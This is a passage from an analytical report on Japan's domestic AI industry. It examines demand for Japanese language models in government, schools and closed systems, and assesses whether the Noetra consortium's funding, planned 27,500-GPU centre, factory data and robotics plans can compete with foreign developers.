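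The agency hopes that government purchases will create steady demand for Japanese models. But its stated principle is to choose models on performance, whether Japanese or foreign, and to let officials select among several. Officials could therefore make little use of a Japanese model even after its supplier wins a contract.

The sums may also be modest. If the government paid a hypothetical 1,000 yen a month for each of 180,000 officials, all the suppliers together would receive 2.16 billion yen a year, about a fifth of the budget for GENIAC's latest cycle. From fiscal 2027, each ministry must also pay for Gennai from its own budget. For NTT or NEC, being able to tell a cautious bank that ministries use its model could be worth more than the fees.

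Local governments could become another group of customers. In April 2026 the agency published part of Gennai's software for anyone to use, and some organisations have already built their own versions. The agency plans a second release for about February 2027, with templates for running models on Sakura's cloud. A town could then keep both the model and its residents' data with Japanese suppliers, though it could also run a foreign open-weight model on the same cloud.

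### Companies and schools that want a closed system

Some organisations do not allow confidential text to leave their own network. A hospital with such a rule cannot send patient records to ChatGPT, so it needs an affordable model that runs on a computer it controls. NTT designed tsuzumi for this market by making it small enough to fit on one GPU, and more than a third of early inquiries about the model came from organisations with sensitive data.

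However, inquiries do not always lead to sales, and NTT's count of AI orders includes services based on foreign models. Use by SoftBank's 20,000 testers and NEC's staff is also poor evidence of demand, because their employers gave them the models.

Customers with closed systems cannot install GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so a Japanese model competes there with foreign open-weight models of similar size, such as gpt-oss-20b or Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. These foreign models are free to download and often better at mathematics and science, but the Japanese model may write better Japanese.

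Most hospitals and town offices also lack the engineers to install a model and keep it running. They may prefer to pay a supplier they already know, which can train the staff and take responsibility when something breaks. That helps NTT, NEC and Fujitsu win customers, but those customers won't necessarily use the suppliers' own models. The suppliers' engineers could install Qwen instead, and NTT used open-weight models for its system that finds security flaws.

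#### The trial in Ibaraki's schools

Schools have a strong reason to use a closed system, because their paperwork can include children's grades, health and family circumstances. On 13 October 2026 Ibaraki, a city in Osaka Prefecture, and the regional telephone company NTT West announced the start of a trial of AI for staff administrative work in some of the city's elementary and junior high schools. The AI runs on what the partners call a purely domestic private language model, and they describe the trial as the first of its kind in Japan, according to クラウド Watch's *茨木市とNTT西日本、国産プライベートLLMを活用した小中学校向け校務AIの実証を開始* (2026). NTT West belongs to the group that makes tsuzumi, so the model is most likely tsuzumi 2.

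The trial, including a review after staff stop using the system, is due to end on 31 March 2027, so staff will have the system for less than five and a half months. That should be long enough to learn whether it saves time on routine documents, but too short to cover a full school year.

Even a good result would not show whether the model needed to be Japanese. To find out, the city would have to give some staff a foreign open-weight model on the same equipment and compare the two. Without this comparison, the trial can mainly show whether a private AI system is useful to schools.

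### What the public uses

About 55% of people aged ten and over in Japan use generative AI, according to *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* (2026). The figure comes from a government survey that questioned 30,001 people online, then selected 1,442 users of generative AI for detailed questions in February 2026.

The secretariat of the Consumer Commission, a government advisory body, published a survey of generative AI users in *生成ＡＩ利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果* (2026). Of the 1,442 users, 72% regularly used a chatbot. When asked which digital services they used often, they most commonly named YouTube, the messaging app LINE and ChatGPT, in that order. More than 70% of those who used generative AI in daily life did so at least once a week, and about a fifth did so every day.

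The survey included 103 men and 103 women from each of seven age groups, so it gives people over 70 as much weight as people in their twenties, who are probably a larger share of users. The ranking could change somewhat in a sample that matched the real mix of ages.

A ranking of services also cannot show the market share of Japanese models. People know they opened ChatGPT or LINE, but they may not know which model wrote an answer inside a shopping app or on a bank's help page. A Japanese model could reach many people this way without being well known. Measuring its share would require figures from the companies that run these services, such as the number of requests they send to each model.

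The survey suggests that consumer chat would be a difficult business for a newcomer. More than half of the users said they would stop using a free AI service if they had to pay for it, and a little over 20% said it would depend on the price. The developer of a new Japanese chatbot would have to compete with free foreign ones while paying for every answer. Global companies can fund their free versions with revenue from paying customers around the world, but a service designed mainly for Japanese speakers has fewer potential customers to cover its costs.

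### Did Japan's chatbots fail to find an audience?

TNW writes that Japan's own chatbots attracted few users in Japan or abroad, but gives no figures. The consumer survey is consistent with the claim about Japan, since the only chatbot in its top three is American, but it does not test the claim about other countries.

Most large Japanese developers did not make a serious attempt to win over the public, although the claim also implies that they did. NTT and NEC designed their models for business customers, and SoftBank began selling access to Sarashina mini only in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared. Sakana AI runs a chat service, but its Namazu model is based on China's Kimi. The public had little opportunity to reject a chatbot based on a leading Japanese model, because few companies promoted one.

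SoftBank employees, many of whom were used to ChatGPT and Gemini, were critical of Sarashina mini in their first feedback. This is the best evidence of how users might have reacted, and it suggests that quality would have been a problem even with better marketing, at least for the early version. But those employees were free to use the foreign services at work. An office that has to keep its documents on its own machines cannot use them, and may be satisfied with a model that SoftBank's staff would not have chosen.

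## Can Noetra do what the earlier developers could not?

Noetra has enough money to train a much larger model than any earlier Japanese developer trained, and from 2028 it should have the computing power too. It is less certain to get the factory data it needs for robots. American and Chinese companies also already have robot models that do useful work.

### Money and people

| Developer | Money | Computing power |
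| --- | --- | --- |
| Average GENIAC project, fourth cycle | 0.9 to 1.25 billion yen | Rented, usually for six months |
| SoftBank | About 168 billion yen for two GPU systems, including METI's share | 25.7 exaFLOPS |
| Noetra | Up to 1 trillion yen over five years | About 27,500 Rubin GPUs from June 2028 (140 megawatts) |
| Moonshot AI (China) | More than 10 billion yuan in cash at the end of 2025, or about 230 billion yen | Unpublished |
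| Anthropic (United States) | $30 billion from one funding round in February 2026, or about 4.8 trillion yen | More than 1,000 megawatts of Google's chips planned for 2026 |

Noetra's allocation for fiscal 2026 alone, 387.3 billion yen, is more than Moonshot had in cash when the year began. Moonshot raised more money during 2026 and released Kimi K3, one of the best open-weight models. Noetra should therefore have enough money to meet METI's first target, which is to match the open models that Japanese companies commonly use.

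Anthropic is far ahead of both. In one funding round, it raised almost five times the maximum Noetra can receive over five years. ChinaTechNews' *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026) calls Noetra's order small compared with Microsoft's plans for data centres with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

The difference in staff size matters less. Noetra planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers developing models in its first year. The LLM-jp-4 report has 17 authors, and DeepSeek's V3 report has about 200. Anthropic employs thousands of people, but many of them do not train models.

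### The planned computing centre

According to NVIDIA (2026), the centre will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that supply the GPUs with data. Each Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, with links fast enough that a program can treat the rack almost as one very large processor. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* reports 382 racks.

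The capacity of 140 megawatts is about 5 kilowatts per GPU, including power for the CPUs, networking and cooling. ABCI 3.0, the AIST supercomputer on which NII trained LLM-jp-4, drew about 3.6 megawatts in a test for the TOP500 supercomputer ranking. In *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), the market-research firm IDC expects Noetra's centre to have at least 30 times ABCI 3.0's theoretical speed.

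Noetra has not published a price. Tom's Hardware estimates the racks alone would cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, based on quotes of $5 million to $7 million each. That is about 310 to 430 billion yen, so the racks could use up most or all of the budget for fiscal 2026. IDC thinks the first year's money will probably go mainly to infrastructure. If Noetra had to pay for the racks later, they would use up two to three years of the remaining funds, which average 153 billion yen a year.

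Running costs are easier to afford. If electricity cost 20 yen per kilowatt-hour, a year's supply at full power would cost about 25 billion yen.

### How long would a trillion-parameter model take to train?

Early press reports expected Noetra to build a model with a trillion parameters. The usual compute rule gives a rough training time for one:

days = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (GPUs × operations per GPU per second × share achieved × 86,400)

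The last number is the seconds in a day. The estimates below use these assumptions:

- All 27,500 GPUs work on one training run without interruption.
- With 8-bit numbers, Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for training, and Noetra's software achieves 30% of that.
- With more precise 16-bit numbers, the rating is 4 × 10¹⁵ and the software achieves 40%.
- A mixture of experts has the same active share as LLM-jp's (about 12%), so 119 billion parameters work on each token.
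- The training text is either 10.5 trillion tokens, as for LLM-jp-4, or 36 trillion, as for Qwen3.

| Model with a trillion parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Days with 8-bit numbers | Days with 16-bit numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture of experts | 10.5 trillion | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 | 2 |
| Mixture of experts | 36 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 2 | 7 |
| Dense | 10.5 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 17 |
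| Dense | 36 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 17 | 57 |

ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs, each rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. IDC's minimum for the centre, 30 times ABCI 3.0, is therefore about three quarters of the 8-bit speed in the table. If the centre only reached that minimum, the 8-bit training times would be about a third longer.

Even if the real figures were several times worse, Noetra could train such a model in weeks or a few months. NII's largest run of 2026, which would occupy 512 H100s for four months, would take the centre 4 to 15 hours. Kimi K3 would take one to three days if Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did Kimi K2.

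The largest American models take much more computing power to train. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Noetra's centre would need 40 days to do that many operations with 8-bit numbers, or more than four months with 16-bit numbers. In mid-2028, Noetra could therefore repeat one of the largest American training runs of three years earlier, but it would have little computing power left for other work during the run.

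Developers also need computing power for more than the final training run. LLM-jp used as much computing to test different text mixtures as it did to pretrain its mixture-of-experts model. Noetra will also need GPUs for reinforcement learning, producing synthetic data and training on video, which can turn into far more tokens than text.

NVIDIA says the centre will support trillion-parameter models "as the AI factory expands". The planned number of GPUs is more than enough for a model of that size, so the phrase probably means that Noetra will install the racks in stages.

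### Two years without the centre

Construction starts in April 2027 and the centre should open in June 2028. By then, Rubin will no longer be Nvidia's newest design. Nvidia's plan in 2025 was to release Rubin Ultra, a faster version, in 2027 and Feynman, a new generation, in 2028. A company that buys those chips will probably pay less per operation than Noetra does.

The wait could be shorter. In 2024, xAI installed 100,000 GPUs in an existing factory building in Memphis in 122 days. Noetra plans to install about a quarter as many but has allowed 14 months for construction alone.

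Until 2028, Noetra will use computers operated by "Japan-based providers", according to NEC, but it has not named them. There are several candidates:

- SoftBank (2026) planned to open a GPU cloud service in October 2026. It includes Nvidia's GB200 systems in Japanese data centres, according to w.media's *SoftBank to launch AI data center GPU cloud in Japan* (2026).
- Sakura Internet, which already supplies NII, planned to offer about 10,800 GPUs, according to NVIDIA.
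- AIST runs ABCI 3.0 and leads the research side of FRONTia, though many other projects use the machine.

These would be enough to train a serious first model. If Noetra rented a tenth of SoftBank's 25.7 exaFLOPS and achieved 40% of the rated speed, training a 33-billion-parameter model like NII's would take about 26 days. A trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 10.5 trillion tokens would take about 85 days, and a dense trillion-parameter model almost two years.

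The first model is due by March 2027, about seven months after NEDO planned to sign the contracts. Noetra could fit an 85-day training run into that time, but a new team would have only about four months left to prepare data, fix mistakes and do post-training. A smaller model would be safer and could still meet METI's first target.

The wait is more of a problem for the omnimodal model, because its deadline of March 2029 is only nine months after the centre is due to open. If construction ran six months late, Noetra would have three months left. It could do much of the training on rented GPUs instead, but it would be using older chips for a model that needs far more computing than the first.

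### Few engineers have trained a model this large

IDC considers the technical side "on solid ground" because Tamba, Okanohara and others leading Noetra are among the few people in Japan who can build a foundation model from scratch. ChinaTechNews reports that Noetra will also draw on engineers from Fujitsu, and Tamba says Noetra's purpose is to bring Japan's fragmented AI efforts together.

Experience from building PLaMo or Sarashina is valuable, but neither model required a machine of this size. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 27,500 GPUs would stop about every two hours, and a run on 512 would stop about every four days. A small team can handle the smaller run's interruptions by hand, but the larger run needs software that saves the model's progress,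 finds the broken part and restarts automatically.

Noetra has time to learn this because it can practise on rented systems of a few thousand GPUs before 2028. Its plan to train new recruits before assigning them to departments should also help.

The lent engineers are a less secure resource. Engineers whom Preferred Networks lends to Noetra cannot work on PLaMo, and SoftBank and NEC still have their own models to maintain. If these companies called their best people back after two years, Noetra would lose them just as the centre opened. Under NEDO's call for proposals, the programme's judges had to consider whether a bidder's reporting lines were clear, but engineers on loan may still look to their home companies for promotion.

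### Will 44 investors share their factory data?

IDC believes the project's success depends on whether the 44 investors hand over their core data. Each company treats its factory records as confidential and as an advantage over competitors. Before putting them in the same system as a rival's, it will want to know where Noetra stores the data, who can see it and how Noetra protects it. IDC expects limited results if the companies supply only their less important records.

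theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty Just Grew a Body* also sees this as the central problem. It argues that if Noetra can train a shared model without giving away the trade secrets that make each company competitive, other countries could copy the method. If not, the programme will be "¥1 trillion of very sophisticated theater".

The plan to share the model widely makes the problem worse. NEDO wants businesses throughout Japan to have access to Noetra's weights, so a machine-tool maker that contributed nothing could use the same model as a competitor that contributed 20 years of records. Each company may therefore prefer to wait for the others to contribute first.

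A contributor does get something in return, because a model usually works best on machines and tasks like those in its training data. Noetra could add to this advantage by giving contributors earlier access or more engineering help. It also has several ways to reduce the risk:

- A company could keep its records and train a copy of the model on its own computers. It would send Noetra only the changes to the weights, and Noetra would combine them with changes from other companies. This is called federated learning. Someone might still be able to recover some information from the changes, and sending them takes a lot of network capacity when the model is large.
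- Noetra could train the shared model on less sensitive data, such as how common materials bend or slip. Each company could then train a private version on its secrets.
- A neutral organisation could hold the data.

NEDO has already tried the last approach on a smaller scale. It set aside up to 20.5 billion yen for a shared platform of robot data, with a review in fiscal 2027 (NEDO, *ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボティクス分野の生成AI基盤モデルの開発に向けたデータプラットフォームに係る開発（委託）公募説明会資料*, 2025), and gave the work to the AI Robot Association, or AIRoA (Chiang, *Japan's NEDO commissions AIRoA to build data platform for robot foundation models*). At the July workshop, a METI official described FRONTia as building on what GENIAC and AIRoA had achieved.

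Noetra does not need an answer immediately, because its first model will learn mainly from text. But negotiations with dozens of companies take time, and Noetra needs to finish them before 2030 to build its robot model.

### One model for banks, steelworks and robots

Companies that do share data may expect something in return. IDC warns that if one investor asks for a model suited to its products and another for priority in its own field, the result could be "optimal for no one". The investors include banks, a drug company, builders and steelmakers as well as robot manufacturers. A bank may want a model that reads loan documents accurately, while Yaskawa may want one that reacts quickly enough to guide a robot arm. Training on banking text uses computing time that Noetra could spend on something else.

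METI's plan partly avoids this conflict, because Noetra builds a shared base and companies adapt it for their own fields. NEDO will hold the rights to the main model, so no investor will own it. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* describes Noetra as majority-owned by SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda. If that is right, the four founders can settle arguments among the other investors, though SoftBank and NEC may disagree about a model that competes with their products.

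IDC suggests judging Noetra's discipline by what it leaves out of its first model. According to GENIAC's account of the July workshop, Yoshihisa Ijiri presented broad early plans covering speech, vision, language, agents, physical reasoning, advanced knowledge and safety, with research on image generation to begin at the same time. This is a lot of work for 100 people, many of them in training. Noetra may do better if it concentrates on a good reasoning model first and leaves image generation to the research track.

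### Funding that depends on a yearly review

Only the first two years of funding are secure, so The Next Web calls the trillion yen "a ceiling rather than a promise". The first contract ends in March 2028, about three months before the centre is due to open. NEDO will therefore have to decide on an extension before Noetra has trained anything on the new machines.

Annual reviews could also encourage a team to tune its model for the next test instead of spending a year on a better method for learning from video. Experienced engineers from abroad are hard to recruit if the team can't promise them jobs beyond March 2028.

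On the other hand, a government should be able to stop funding a model if it is poor or if a free alternative makes it unnecessary. The state will also find it hard to abandon a nearly finished centre that cost hundreds of billions of yen, so the reviews are less of a threat than they look. The greater danger may be that NEDO keeps funding a weak model to avoid wasting the hardware. NEDO could reduce this risk by deciding in advance how else to use the centre, such as by renting its GPUs to NII and GENIAC developers.

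### What would still be foreign if everything went well?

| Part | Where it comes from | If supply stopped after the centre opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs and CPUs | Nvidia, which has them made mainly in Taiwan | Installed chips would keep working, but Noetra could not get spares or newer ones |
| Networking | Nvidia's Spectrum-X switches and BlueField processors | The same |
| Basic software | Nvidia's CUDA and related libraries | Installed copies would keep working, but updates and help would stop |
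| Design of the centre | Nvidia's DSX platform | Little immediate effect, but expansion would be harder |
| Models used to write training data | Noetra's choice, not yet public | Noetra could keep the data and any downloaded models |

Noetra is most at risk before the centre opens. If the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to Japan in 2027, Noetra could have a building but no GPUs. A restriction imposed after the GPUs were delivered would harm Noetra more slowly, as parts failed and the chips became outdated.

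More foreign companies may join the project. *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone* (Tu, 2026) describes the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn as a likely infrastructure partner. Foxconn is the parent company of Sharp, one of Noetra's investors.

Noetra could avoid foreign models in its training data, but that would be expensive. LLM-jp and Preferred Networks both used them to write or select some of their training text, and a new developer has no strong model of its own to do this work. PLaMo could do some of it, if Preferred Networks agreed to suitable terms. NEDO's call for proposals required the judges to check that the project would respect the rights in existing models. This probably rules out training on a closed model's answers if its terms forbid it. Noetra could use open-licensed models such as gpt-oss-120b, though its own model might learn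 their mistakes.

#### Is one supplier too few?

The Next Web criticises Japan for handing "the entire stack to a single American vendor". theCUBE Research makes the same point more mildly, calling this sovereignty "with an asterisk".

IDC replies that critics who see only dependence on Nvidia, which supplies the computing, overlook Japan's aim to own the factory data and the models that Noetra builds from it. IDC accepts that using Nvidia's technology could deepen the dependence, but considers it more important whether the project produces something useful.

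The reply is convincing for a model that already exists. Once a factory has the weights, it can run them for years without Nvidia's permission, and engineers can usually adapt a finished model to another company's chips. Owning the weights is less helpful for training the next model, because Noetra will have written its training software for Nvidia's hardware and will need thousands of new GPUs. Because models go out of date quickly, each one would give Japan security for only a few years.

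Buying chips from another supplier would not have helped much, because the main alternatives for training at this scale, from AMD and Google, are also American. MN-Core 2, a chip from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, has been used to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model, a much smaller task than pretraining one with a trillion parameters. Even the successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, planned for about 2030, will involve Nvidia, which is building it with RIKEN and Fujitsu, according to Tom's Hardware. Noetra could still limit the risk by testing each finished model on at least one other kind of chip.

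### Can Japan win in robots?

#### How large is Japan's lead in hardware?

TNW and theCUBE Research put Japan's share of the world market for industrial robots at about 70%, but neither names a source. METI has used the same figure for 2022, but the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reported that Japan supplied 45% of the world's industrial robots in 2020.

The federation's figures for 2024 make 70% implausible, at least by number of robots. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots that year, and Chinese manufacturers supplied 57% of those, or about 31% of the world total. Japan would have had to supply all of the other 69%, but European companies such as ABB and Kuka also sell many robots. The 70% may refer to sales value, an earlier year or a particular type of robot.

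Japan is still one of the two largest producers, so Noetra has customers nearby. But a lead in hardware can disappear. Japanese companies held about half of the world chip market at their peak in the 1980s and less than a tenth by the late 2010s, according to theCUBE Research.

#### How far have foreign robot models come?

Most new robot models are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that one of its models had made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home and assembled boxes in a factory. The company had improved the model with reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts.

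Investors are still funding new competitors, such as Enigma, which raised $71 million in July 2026 to develop robot foundation models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Enigma raises $71M to develop foundation models for robots* (2026).

Chinese developers build robots and also share data. AgiBot had made its 5,000th robot by December 2025, and in September 2026 it published 11,430 recorded robot movements for reinforcement learning (Le Fil Robotique, *Vidéo : une entreprise chinoise publie 11 430 trajectoires robotiques pour la recherche*, 2026). Noetra could use such data, but so could every competitor.

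No one has won the competition in AI-powered robotics yet. The Star's *In the AI 'Robogym', machines train to be more like humans* (2026) reported at the end of October that it was still unclear whether such robots could live up to their promise. Working safely beside people for years is much harder than making coffee for a day, and a factory that loses money whenever a line stops needs robots that make far fewer errors than a demonstration allows. Noetra therefore has a better chance of catching up in robotics than in chatbots.

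#### Does Japan have more useful data?

The case for robots depends on Japan's factory data, but foreign companies have been collecting their own. Generalist, an American start-up, said in November 2025 that it had trained a model on more than 270,000 hours of data from robots and people handling objects, and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

| Japanese project | Planned data |
| --- | --- |
| Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, delicate factory work | About 5,000 hours |
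| Robots in 35 homes | About 7,000 hours |
| SB Intuitions, two-armed robots | About 10,000 hours |
| Atom, a humanoid robot | 150,000 hours by September 2029 |

Together, the first three projects would produce about as much data as Generalist says it collects in two weeks. Atom's plan is much larger, but its target for 2029 is little more than half of what Generalist already had in 2025. Atom also wants its robot to complete 90% of familiar tasks and 75% of tasks in new places, as measured by Atom's own tests, according to NEDO's *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発*.

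Hours are a crude measure of training data, because a robot could learn more about welding from one hour of a skilled welder's work, with the force and heat recorded, than from a thousand hours of folding towels. Japan may have only a few years to record such skills. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in Tokyo that AI could pass on what Japan's retiring welders and machinists know, according to ChinaTechNews. However, most existing factory records were not made to capture these skills, and a log of a machine's temperature, for example, does not show how an expert moved.

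#### Noetra's investors already use Nvidia's models

IDC reports that Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki Heavy Industries and other Japanese manufacturers committed to building on Nvidia's open models in the week that Nvidia announced the computing centre. The models include Cosmos, which predicts and generates scenes from the physical world, and GR00T, which controls robots. Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki have all invested in Noetra. Nvidia is also offering Japanese companies industry-specific models and hardware for running AI outside data centres, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA and Japan Launch 27,500-GPU Vera Rubin AI Factory*.

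These companies may want to use both Noetra's first model and NVIDIA's GR00T. Noetra's model could turn a Japanese instruction into a plan for the job, while GR00T controlled the robot's arm. NVIDIA expects Noetra's weights to be available alongside its own models, and it sells the chips whichever model a customer picks. Fanuc also has good reason to invest in Noetra in case NVIDIA's terms get worse.

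But Noetra does not plan to finish its model for the physical world until March 2031. By then, Fanuc and Yaskawa could have spent more than four years collecting data, training staff and testing safety with Nvidia's models. IDC notes that such testing takes a long time where lives are at risk, so a manufacturer will not want to repeat it for a model that is only slightly better.

The market may also still be small. IDC expects Japan's sales of commercial humanoid robots to grow from 14.2 billion yen in 2027 to more than 47 billion in 2030, which is less than 5% of FRONTia's maximum budget. Factory arms are a much larger business than humanoids. Noetra could most plausibly do better than Nvidia there, because the arms' makers are Noetra shareholders and could give it records that Nvidia does not have.
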